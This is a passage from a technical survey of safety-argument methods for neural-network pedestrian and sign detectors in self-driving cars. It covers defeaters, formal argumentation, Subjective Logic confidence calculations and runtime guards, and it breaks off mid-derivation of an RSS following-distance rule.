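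ASPIC+ is a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules and uses these to determine which arguments attack which. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, distinguish strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption in its favour. An attack can target an uncertain premise, the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or the application of such a rule. It cannot target a strict step, so any fault must lie in that step's premises. Dung's procedure then computes which arguments survive.

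With B reworded, four defeasible rules are enough for the example:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1&:\ \text{passed its tests}\Rightarrow\text{safe}\\
d_2&:\ \text{not shown to work in night rain}\Rightarrow\neg d_1\\
d_3&:\ \text{passed night-rain tests}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{not shown to work in night rain})\\
d_4&:\ \text{labels unchecked}\Rightarrow\neg d_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\neg d_1$ means that rule $d_1$ does not apply in this case. Unchecked labels now block the inference from passing the night-rain tests to working in night rain, as they should. With the original wording, C would establish that the tests contain night rain. That step is strict, because passing a night-rain test implies that one exists. D would therefore have nothing to attack, and the detector would still count as safe.

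Writing out the rules also reveals a decision that the letters A to D did not show. The conclusion of C contradicts a premise of B, so that premise and C attack each other. In ASPIC+, an attack fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. The engineers therefore have to state that test results outrank the presumption that nobody has shown the detector to work. Without this ranking, the grounded extension contains neither B nor C, and it excludes A even before D is added.

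Rushby would avoid defeasible rules. He would add the premise that the tests cover the ODD, make $d_1$ strict, and let B attack the new premise. Modgil and Prakken note that some researchers think this kind of translation produces counterintuitive results, and they see merit in modelling how people jump to conclusions and later withdraw them. Both versions give the same answer for the night-rain example, but the deductive one has a practical advantage because a reviewer who reads "the tests cover the ODD" may think of night rain.

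### Three kinds of defeater

In safety engineering, a defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, for example that the detector missed a pedestrian in a road trial. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the test log comes from an older version of the software. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the detector passed its tests, but none of them covered rain at night, so it may still be unsafe.

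Each type of defeater calls for a different repair. New software tests would resolve the undermining defeater, but the undercutting one requires new images. A rebutting defeater may require changing the car itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* observes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, as they question their own arguments, and describes a series of workshops for finding defeaters deliberately.

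### How Assurance 2.0 checks a contested case

In Assurance 2.0, reviewers can attach an objection, called a defeater, to any part of the diagram. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, considered but rejected non-monotonic logics. Those logics are used to work out what to conclude while objections remain open, but a developer should settle every objection before release and, until then, needs to know which parts of the case are in doubt.

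The method gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone raises a defeater against it, even if nobody has investigated the defeater yet. If the investigation shows that the defeater is true, the claim stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a lack of night-rain tests, for instance, does not prove that the detector is unsafe. The claim regains its earlier value only if the defeater turns out to be false.

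An ordinary defeater of a defeater makes it unsupported and not false, so it does not rescue the original claim. To do that, the developers must mark the counter-objection as exact, meaning that it is the precise negation of the defeater it targets. They have to make this judgement themselves. The difference from Dung's procedure shows in the night-rain example:

| Arguments raised so far | Grounded extension | Value of "the detector is safe" in Assurance 2.0 |
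|---|---|---|
| A | A | True |
| A, B | B | Unsupported |
| A, B, C | A, C | True if C is the exact negation of B, otherwise unsupported |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | Unsupported |

Assurance 2.0 is more cautious in the third row, which seems right for safety because an objection to an objection often weakens the original objection without disposing of it. But any doubt, even an irrelevant one, blocks the top claim, because the software treats every defeater as relevant. The defeater "the car is yellow" would block the claim as effectively as missing night-rain tests. When the report appeared in May 2024, the software could not yet handle false claims.

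Developers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk if they can justify tolerating it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, stresses that a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. It also proposes a way to prioritize defeaters, since new ones may turn up after release. A carmaker's top claim could therefore lose its support when a million cars are already on the road. The logic would show that the claim is no longer supported, but people would have to decide whether to recall the cars, restrict the function or keep it running during the investigation.

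### Arguing by elimination

In eliminative argumentation, developers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why it might be, rather than arguing directly that it is safe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing scientific theories by refuting the reasons why they might be false. The method is meant to counteract confirmation bias, because people who look for faults are less likely to collect only favourable evidence.

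Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. To show that the light works, they assume that it is faulty and refute each possible reason: a faulty bulb, a faulty switch or faulty wiring. But under their printed rule for a list of alternatives, the parent claim is true if any alternative is true, and unsupported otherwise. Refuting all three reasons therefore leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, so their rules do not quite establish that the light works.

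The rule is cautious for a good reason. It follows from the claim that a faulty bulb, switch or wiring makes the light faulty, and this claim leaves room for other causes, such as a power cut. Refuting the alternatives proves that the light works only with a premise in the other direction:

$$\text{faulty}\rightarrow(\text{bulb}\vee\text{switch}\vee\text{wiring})$$

For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding premise is that if the detector is unsafe, it is unsafe for one of the listed reasons. This restates the side-claim "all hazards are identified". Eliminative argumentation may well help people find more reasons why a detector could be unsafe, but it needs this premise as much as a positive argument does.

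### Translating a case into a logic program

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming that can handle exceptions. An engineer writes facts and rules, and a solver works out which claims follow. In the translation that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the detector's claim would look roughly like this:

```
detector_safe :- tests_passed, -tests_lack_night_rain.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The minus sign stands for strict negation, so the rule applies only if the solver can prove that the tests do not lack night rain. An objection that someone has raised therefore blocks the claim until it is refuted. The language also has a weaker negation, written `not`, which holds whenever the solver finds no proof of the negated statement, so using it here would let the claim stand even if nobody had investigated the objection. If nobody has raised the objection, the translator leaves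 out the last term, and the claim follows from `tests_passed` alone.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes adding such a translation to the Assurance 2.0 software. After users split each claim into object, property and environment, the software exports the top claim as a query for a solver called s(CASP). If the claim follows, the solver returns the chain of reasons. If it does not, a query for its negation returns the unresolved defeaters.

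Because the claims now have some internal structure, the solver can also check rules about their content, which goes beyond checking the shape of a diagram. The team tried this on a safety case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. One rule detects contradictions, such as a component described as having both no vulnerabilities and residual security risks. Another requires every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the solver found a security assessment that the case did not describe as complete. Such rules can be run again after every change to the case.

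Murugesan and colleagues call the requirement about assessments a completeness rule, but it covers only objects that the safety case's writers have already listed. If SMIRK's developers listed only missed pedestrians and ghost braking as hazards, a rule could confirm that the case deals with both, but it could not detect that rear-end collisions are missing. The team reports positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but not how many mistakes were found or how much time was saved, so Graydon's question about the benefit remains open here too.

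### Objections from language models

Since a checker can use only the objections somebody has entered, researchers have asked whether language models could supply more of them. Torin Viger, of the University of Toronto, and his colleagues proposed the idea but, according to *CoDefeater* (2024), did not report an empirical evaluation. *CoDefeater* tested its feasibility by examining how well models identify defeaters in two case studies. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Viger presented practical experience with generated defeaters to a group concerned with software certification. The study of GPT-4 Turbo applied that model to eliminative arguments, but the model is now several generations old, so its performance is a poor guide to what current models could do.

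Measuring performance at this task is difficult. Researchers can compare a model's objections with a list that experts wrote for the same system, but a perfect score would show only that the model can replace those experts. The objections missing from the experts' list are more valuable, but there is no answer key for them. A better test would give the model a safety case as it stood before some failure came to light. For SMIRK, researchers could give the model a description of the training images and check whether its objections mention work clothes. But SMIRK's results have been public since 2022, so a current model may reproduce them from its training data.

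The number of objections is also a problem. If a model proposes 500 and an engineer needs half an hour to deal with each, the work takes 250 hours, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0 the top claim stays unsupported until the last objection is dealt with. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, expects nuisance objections to become easier to discard as a case matures, because the developers will already have answered most of them. This is plausible for repeated objections, but a new one about a neural network may need new test images before anyone can tell whether it is a nuisance.

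### Defeater Cards

A list of objections, or defeaters, is of little use to later reviewers unless it records why someone raised or dismissed each one. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and arranged the criteria into a one-page form with six questions: what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where it applies and how the developers respond. The form also has a field for risks that remain after the response. The paper presents two completed cards, and an online collection holds twelve more from seven systems.

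One of the two cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the system can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card mistakenly lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit, although a delay of 1.6 seconds would meet that limit. The card's response is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which may reduce glare but does not address radar clutter, another cause the card names.

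The card puts the relevant statements on one page, which makes both problems easy to spot and is a point in the format's favour. But a completed card can still contain a weak answer, as both problems show. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers pick objections they can easily answer to make the case look robust. They have not yet studied how engineers or auditors use the cards.

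### Use in automotive perception

Dung's and ASPIC+'s methods have hardly been used in automotive perception. No published safety case for a car's detector appears to compute a grounded extension or construct its arguments in ASPIC+. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* comes closest in subject, but it relies on people to find and judge the defeaters. The worked examples of the more formal methods mainly involve drones, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Suitable software does exist, since according to Bloomfield and colleagues the commercial tool Astah GSN supports a more complex form of defeasible reasoning than theirs.

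The night-rain example shows that such an application is technically possible. But the calculation would probably add little, because chains of real objections to a detector are rarely too long for an engineer to follow. The method could be more useful when suppliers, carmakers and assessors maintain hundreds of linked arguments and someone replaces a test set that many of those arguments rely on.

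### Objections that nobody has raised

A single new argument can remove any argument from a grounded extension. Suppose A is in the extension, and we add an argument X that attacks A and that nothing attacks. X belongs to $F(\emptyset)$ and therefore to the new grounded extension. A grounded extension never contains two arguments if one attacks the other, so A is no longer in it. A reviewer can check that the extension was calculated correctly from the listed arguments, but this cannot show that no argument like X is missing from the list.

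Developers can try to estimate how many objections they have missed. Suppose two teams search independently, one finding 20 objections and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's objections. If it found two thirds of all objections, there are 30 in total, and the combined list of 25 lacks five. This estimate is too low if some objections are hard for everybody to think of. Using two language models as the teams could worsen the underestimate, since they have learned from much the same text.

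Rushby concedes that, in practice, a case counts as indefeasible when its developers cannot imagine any new information that would make them retract it, so the judgment depends on their imagination as well as on the car. He answers the objection that nobody can anticipate every unknown by arguing that the evidence that a list of hazards is complete can include the past effectiveness of the method used to search for them. That record can be long for conventional systems, but it is short for learned perception, and a method that worked for one network may miss the weaknesses of the next.

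Rushby also distinguishes two ways in which evidence can fail. Testing is always incomplete, and developers can manage this "graduated" defeat by testing more. In "noetic" defeat, something wrong or missing, such as a faulty standard for judging the test results, undermines the evidence altogether. Developers must eliminate every defeater of this kind. Unchecked labels are one example, because they are the standard for judging a detector.

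With a neural network, developers often cannot tell in advance whether a gap in the tests is ordinary incompleteness or a defeater. Before SMIRK's developers tested the construction worker, his absence from the data looked like ordinary incompleteness. When they tested him, he accounted for most of the missed frames that the anomaly detector added. Nobody can tell from the network's parameters whether clothing affects the result, so every untested kind of clothing, weather or posture is a potential defeater, and the developers have to choose which to test before they know which matter.

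## Calculating confidence in a safety argument

A carmaker usually has to decide whether to release a pedestrian detector while some doubts remain. Even small doubts can add up across an argument. Suppose a safety claim follows from 20 premises, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the assessors don't know how the premises depend on each other, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Researchers have therefore proposed assigning numbers to the claims and calculating how much confidence to place in the top claim.

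### Confidence and failure rates

The claim "the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians" contains a failure rate, but the claim itself is either true or false. Confidence is the degree of belief that it is true. An assessor might be very confident that the detector misses at most 10% of pedestrians but doubt that it misses at most 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability inside a claim internal and confidence in the claim external.

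A release decision needs both. If $c$ is the confidence in the safety argument, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest estimating the overall risk as

$$R=c\,R_{\text{right}}+(1-c)\,R_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $R_{\text{right}}$ is the risk if the argument is correct and $R_{\text{wrong}}$ the risk if it is not. Suppose a carmaker is 95% confident that its cars crash once per million kilometres, but thinks they would crash once per 10,000 kilometres if the argument were wrong. The estimate is then about one crash per 170,000 kilometres, and more than four fifths of that risk comes from the 5% doubt.

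### Belief without a full set of probabilities

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting people assign weight to sets of possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a noisy sensor that detects the colour of a traffic light. Suppose the sensor's data justify a weight of 0.6 for "red", 0.3 for "red or yellow" and 0.1 for "any colour". Belief in a statement is the total weight of the sets that imply it, so belief in red is 0.6. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the opposite. None of these sets implies "yellow or green", so belief in that is 0 and red has a plausibility of 1.

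Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their weights, dropping contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest to add up to 1. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose a camera gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist", while a lidar gives 0.99 to "lamp post" and 0.01 to "cyclist". The only combination without a contradiction is "cyclist", so the rule gives it a weight of 1, meaning complete certainty, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this objection with a medical example. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) reports Audun Jøsang's view that such problems arise mainly because people misjudge what kind of situation they are modelling. His system, Subjective Logic, offers different operators for different situations.

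### Opinions in Subjective Logic

An opinion about a statement consists of a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$, an uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability one would give the statement without any evidence, often 0.5. After $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against, the opinion is

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

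The prior weight $W$ is usually 2 and controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. The expected probability of the statement is

$$E=b+a\,u$$

One success and one failure give an uncertainty of 0.5, and 500 of each give 0.002, although the expected probability is 0.5 both times.

Suppose a detector was right in 998 test frames and wrong in 2. With $W=2$, belief is 998/1,002, or 0.996, and disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.002. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.997.

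This opinion is about the statement "the detector will be right in the next frame of this kind", so its value of 0.996 is close to the detector's success rate. Confidence in a claim about the error rate has to be calculated from the probability distribution that corresponds to the opinion, a beta distribution with parameters 999 and 3. If the frames are independent, that distribution gives 99.7% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, 88% that it is at most 0.5%, and only 8% that it is at most 0.1%. An engineer who gave 0.996 as the confidence in the last of these claims would overstate it about twelvefold.

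### From test frames to a parent claim

Conjunction applies when two independent statements must both be true. For statements $x$ and $y$, the operator is

$$b=b_xb_y+\frac{(1-a_x)a_y\,b_xu_y+a_x(1-a_y)\,u_xb_y}{1-a_xa_y},\qquad d=d_x+d_y-d_xd_y$$

with the remainder as uncertainty and $a_xa_y$ as the new base rate. The fraction looks complicated, but it is there so that the expected probabilities multiply as they do in ordinary probability theory.

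In the detector example, "right" meant that the output agreed with the label. Suppose someone rechecks 100 labels and finds 98 correct, which gives a belief of 0.961 that a label is correct. The conjunction of "the detector agrees with the label" and "the label is correct" has a belief of 0.964, a disbelief of 0.022 and an uncertainty of 0.014.

Conditional deduction carries an opinion from a premise $P$ to a conclusion $C$. It needs an opinion about $C$ if $P$ is true and another if $P$ is false, and it follows the law of total probability:

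$$P(C)=P(P)\,P(C\mid P)+P(\neg P)\,P(C\mid\neg P)$$

Suppose the conclusion is that the detector finds the pedestrian in the next frame on the road. The engineers give the inference from test frames to the road a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and cautiously treat the conclusion as false if the premise is false. Belief in the conclusion is then the product of the two beliefs, $0.964\times0.95$, or 0.916. Uncertainty rises from 0.014 to 0.063, mostly because of the inference. Even an unlimited number of perfect test frames could not raise belief in the conclusion above 0.95.

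Cumulative fusion combines independent evidence about the same statement. For opinions made from counts, it adds the counts. If someone fuses the 1,000-frame test with itself, uncertainty falls from 0.002 to 0.001 without any new evidence. A similar error can happen by accident when two metrics come from the same test set, or when a test contains long runs of nearly identical frames. Subjective Logic has a separate operator for dependent evidence, averaging fusion, but people have to recognise the dependence before they can use it correctly.

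### A contract for recognising construction signs

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich and its partners have applied Subjective Logic to safety arguments in a series of papers. The 2024 paper by Herd and colleagues starts from a safety contract, under which the network's output must meet certain guarantees whenever certain assumptions about the input hold. The argument needs opinions on whether the assumptions hold, whether the guarantees hold when the assumptions do, and whether the system remains safe when the assumptions fail.

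The example is a highway driving function that must hand control back to the driver at construction sites. The team trained a network on photographs of German traffic signs, and it found 500 construction signs and missed 10:

| Statement | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and weather are as specified | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | "Very likely true with high confidence" |
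| If so, the network classifies every construction sign correctly | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 500 hits, 10 misses |
| If not, the car notices and switches the function off | 0 | 0 | 1 | No information |
| The function meets its safety requirements | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | Calculated |

The ten misses show that the claim "the network classifies every sign correctly" is false, yet it has a belief of 0.977 because the success rate was again used as the confidence. A claim such as "the network misses at most 3% of construction signs" would avoid the contradiction, but the team would then have to calculate confidence in it from the beta distribution.

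Herd and colleagues report an expected probability of 0.98 for the top claim. With base rates of 0.5, the law of total probability gives only about 0.94, so the expected failure probability would be 6% instead of 2%. The results probably differ because Subjective Logic can derive a conclusion's base rate from the other opinions. With no evidence about what happens when the assumptions fail, this base rate comes out at about 0.98, which in effect treats the function as equally reliable with a working camera and a faulty one.

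### Objections that lower a number

In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater blocks the top claim. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) instead lets defeaters change the opinion about a claim. Its refuting challenger moves belief to disbelief without changing uncertainty. If a claim has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and belief in the objection is 0.3, a proportional shift reduces belief in the claim to 0.63 and raises disbelief to 0.27. The paper also defines a sceptical challenger, presumably for objections that cast doubt on a claim without contradicting it.

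This allows for minor objections, which Assurance 2.0 handles clumsily. But it also lets a carmaker release a car with a serious objection unresolved if the final confidence is high enough. Deciding whether missing night-rain tests should lower confidence by 3% or stop the release requires a judgment about safety, which the operator doesn't provide.

Another approach is to count the objections, or defeaters, that developers have ruled out. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes the institute's tool for calculating belief, disbelief and uncertainty for GSN goals from this count. In its example, developers have ruled out 15 of 29 defeaters. If they added 20 trivial ones and dismissed them all, the share ruled out would rise from 52% to 71% although the system had not changed. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence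 measures in general to create an illusion of rigour.

### An opinion for every line in the diagram

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to whole GSN diagrams. Each goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion. The method combines subgoals by conjunction if the goal needs all of them, and by disjunction if any one would be enough. It uses fusion to combine independent arguments for the same goal. To get from the combined subgoals to the parent goal, it uses conditional deduction, so every inference needs its own pair of opinions.

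In the paper's example, three items of evidence support a top goal through several layers of subgoals. The team gave each inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With complete belief in all the evidence, the top goal had a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, all of it from the inferences. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three items of evidence, the top goal had a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

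Under these rules, a long argument yields low belief in its conclusion. A simple chain of ten inferences, each with a belief of 0.95, reduces belief to 0.60. Splitting a large inference into small ones makes it easier to review, but lowers the final belief unless the engineers assign each small inference a higher belief than the large one.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

Opinions can also change after release. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, demonstrate this in a simulator, using a network that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then increased the uncertainty because they did not know how good the test data were.

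During the drive, a monitor records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method converts the counts into an opinion, fuses it with the existing one, and then applies the refuting challenger so that violations have an immediate effect.

Suppose a window contains two violations, ignoring the added uncertainty for now. Fusion alone would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955. The challenger then moves a sixth of that belief to disbelief, leaving 0.796. Restoring belief to its earlier level would take about 8,900 frames without a violation, or 15 minutes of driving at ten frames a second. The added uncertainty would give new frames more weight and so speed up recovery. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they want a warning to lower belief immediately.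 The result is therefore better used to trigger an investigation than as a probability.

The threshold causes a more serious problem, because a network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and belief in its performance would keep rising. The original test counted cones, whereas the monitor counts frames in which fewer than half the cones are missing, yet fusion treats both as evidence for the same claim. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones. The simulator supplies them, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a second sensor, which would also make mistakes.

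### Full confidence in a goal that does not follow

Cheng and colleagues used the gap in their bounding-box argument to criticise earlier methods that relied on Dempster's rule. The goal G1 does not follow from E1, about the training data, and E2, about the enlarged boxes, without E3, the premise about the labels. Yet someone fully confident in E1 and E2 could use the rule to calculate full confidence in G1. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure is at best an upper bound.

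Even that is slightly too favourable, because a goal can be true when its premises are false. For example, boxes as large as the image satisfy G1 however poor the training data are. Conditional deduction can represent this case because it requires an opinion about the conclusion if the premise is false.

The 2026 semantics also partly addresses the main criticism, because engineers now have to state an opinion about the inference from E1 and E2 to G1. An engineer who has noticed the problem with the labels can make that opinion completely uncertain, which reduces belief in G1 to zero, but one who has missed it may enter 0.95 and get a belief of 0.95 in G1. The method lets engineers record the doubt, but they still have to find the missing premise themselves.

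### Testing the methods on extreme cases

Most papers on confidence calculate one example and get a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods, changed the published examples, and found implausible results for nine. Of the other three methods, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for their purpose.

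In six methods, good evidence could hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested one method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, on an argument covering 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the top claim scored 0.801. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

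Another method calculated confidence in a system's safety from the claim that the team had eliminated two hazards and the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third method gave a hazard log a high trust rating if someone other than the engineer who wrote it had verified it and training records existed, even if both engineers were known to be incompetent.

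With the conjunction operator in the 2026 semantics, bad evidence about one hazard still shows in the result. If disbelief in one hazard claim is 0.9, disbelief in the conjunction is at least 0.9. But the operator can overstate disbelief when there are many claims. If 21 claims each have a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, disbelief in their conjunction is $1-0.9^{21}$, or 0.89. This is correct if the claims are independent. If they all depend on the same network and the same test set, their errors probably overlap, and 0.89 is far too pessimistic.

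### Choosing the rule before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that nobody has checked for soundness. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first resolve the defeaters and decide whether each claim is true, and they calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. A hazard claim with very poor evidence would fail this check, as would a list of hazards with 0.1% confidence in its completeness.

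They also abandoned their own earlier rules, which multiplied confidences or added up doubts, because the top claim always came out very low. The new method asks how the subclaims relate to each other. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the options include:

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
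| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each addresses all concerns, with independent gaps | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence. The most favourable rule suits a camera, a radar and a lidar that fail for unrelated reasons. If heavy snow blinds all three, their failures are not independent, and a confidence of 0.997 is much too high.

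The average still depends on how developers divide up the subclaims. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, one subclaim at 95% and another at 50% average 72.5%. If ten subclaims at 95% replace the first, the average rises to 90.9%. They consider this contrived, because a real argument divides naturally and each smaller subclaim would have less evidence behind it. The division is less natural for learned perception, because developers can treat daylight as one condition or split it into ten, and nothing in the network determines which is right. The method also allows developers to weight subclaims by risk, which solves the problem if the weights are right. If the ten parts together keep the weight of the original subclaim, the result stays at 72.5%.

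### Where the numbers come from

When data exist, engineers can form a conditional opinion from counts, as they do for test frames. For the inference from test results to performance on the road, however, each observation would be a whole detector that did well in its tests and then succeeded or failed in use. If 18 of 20 such detectors had succeeded, belief in the inference would be 0.82 and uncertainty 0.09, but few carmakers could compile a record of even 20 detectors.

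Otherwise, the opinions come from experts. In the 2024 contract, an expert's phrase, "very likely true with high confidence", was converted into a belief of 0.874 using a chart that assigns a region of possible opinions to each phrase. The expert supplied only the phrase, so the three-decimal precision comes from the chart. The 2026 paper on GSN says that eliciting opinions is not its focus, and Herd and colleagues list the growing number of conditional opinions as an open problem. An argument with 150 inferences would need 300 conditional opinions.

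These judgements can affect the result more than the measurements do. In a simple argument from the 998 correct frames to performance on the road, an inference rated 0.95 gives a belief of 0.946. If the detector had made ten errors instead of two, the belief would be 0.939. With two errors but another expert's moderately different rating of 0.80, the belief would be 0.797, a drop about twenty times as large.

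There is little evidence on how much experts agree. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski in which 31 master's students rated argument steps on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Neither study measured whether two experts would give the same opinion about a neural network. Graydon and Holloway proposed testing this kind of repeatability, and whether systems with high calculated confidence later have fewer accidents.

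Some researchers prefer to express confidence in words. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) developed a method called Certus that lets engineers write statements such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true". The software represents such phrases as fuzzy sets, which a value can partly belong to, and combines them using rules the engineers write. *Certus* (2025) describes an automatic check that these rules treat defeaters sensibly before any calculation starts. With this method, experts don't have to give more precise numbers than they can justify, but they still have to agree on what "very high" means.

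Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, go further and replace the scale with three values, arguing that a number does not show how much its author knew. They count a claim as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, representative and trustworthy, or if someone can reliably control or monitor whether the claim holds. Otherwise, they count it as uncertain.

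They illustrate this with a network that finds cracks in photographs. It matched human experts on the test images, but the experts might find more cracks by inspecting the real structure than by looking at pictures. Nobody had checked, so the top claim stayed uncertain. Subjective Logic would have given the same claim a number that depended on how an expert rated an untested inference.

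## Proving the safety of the system around the network

When confidence in a network depends on an expert's guess about how it will perform on the road, engineers can design the car to depend less on the network. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a short position paper by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), argues for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby think that attempts to make an opaque network trustworthy in itself rarely produce credible assurance. They recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and checking its output from outside while the car is driving.

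Their reason is that testing alone is never enough for a critical system. As in Assurance 2.0, engineers must also understand the system almost completely, which is possible for conventional software but not for a large network. A self-driving car usually contains plenty of conventional software, so the approach suits it better than it suits a chatbot. It suits a car like Wayve's less well because a single network does all the driving, but a guard could still compare that network's planned path with obstacles that a separate sensor detects.

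### Guards without machine learning

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) turned this design into a safety argument in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. In their example, only the sensor contains a neural network. Guards detect when something is wrong, and recovery functions respond, for instance by slowing or stopping the car. The templates exclude machine learning from both. Assessors need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and a guard that contained a network might be impossible to verify.

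The templates describe three types of guard:

- An environment guard detects conditions in which the network performs badly. For a drone that cannot fly in poor light, a photocell may be enough.
- A health guard detects signs that the network's answer is unstable. One method makes small changes to the most influential parts of the input and counts how often the answer stays the same.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits.

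SMIRK's handwritten rules against flying pedestrians are a behaviour guard. Its anomaly detector works as an environment guard, but the templates would rule it out because it is a network. SMIRK's results support excluding networks, since the anomaly detector repeatedly rejected the construction worker after being trained on people in other clothes. The templates list guards that reject too much among the reasons to doubt such a design.

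Conventional guards need a simple fact that separates good outputs from bad ones. One of the templates' sample claims is that a GPS guard removes 80% of false traffic light detections. Such a guard could compare each detection with a map of known traffic lights. It would reject a red balloon over a field that the network mistook for a traffic light, but also a real temporary light at roadworks. For many errors, no such fact is available. If the network places a pedestrian one metre too far to the left, the position is still plausible, so a fixed limit will not reveal the mistake.

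### A theorem about following distance

Planners are easier to reason about than detectors because engineers can write down what a planner should do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of camera systems for cars, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that people can check than as a method of driving safely.

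The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the rules allow for, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react and accelerates at $a_{\max}$ until then. After that, it brakes at only $b_{\min}$, the least that the rules require. The gap is large enough if it is at least

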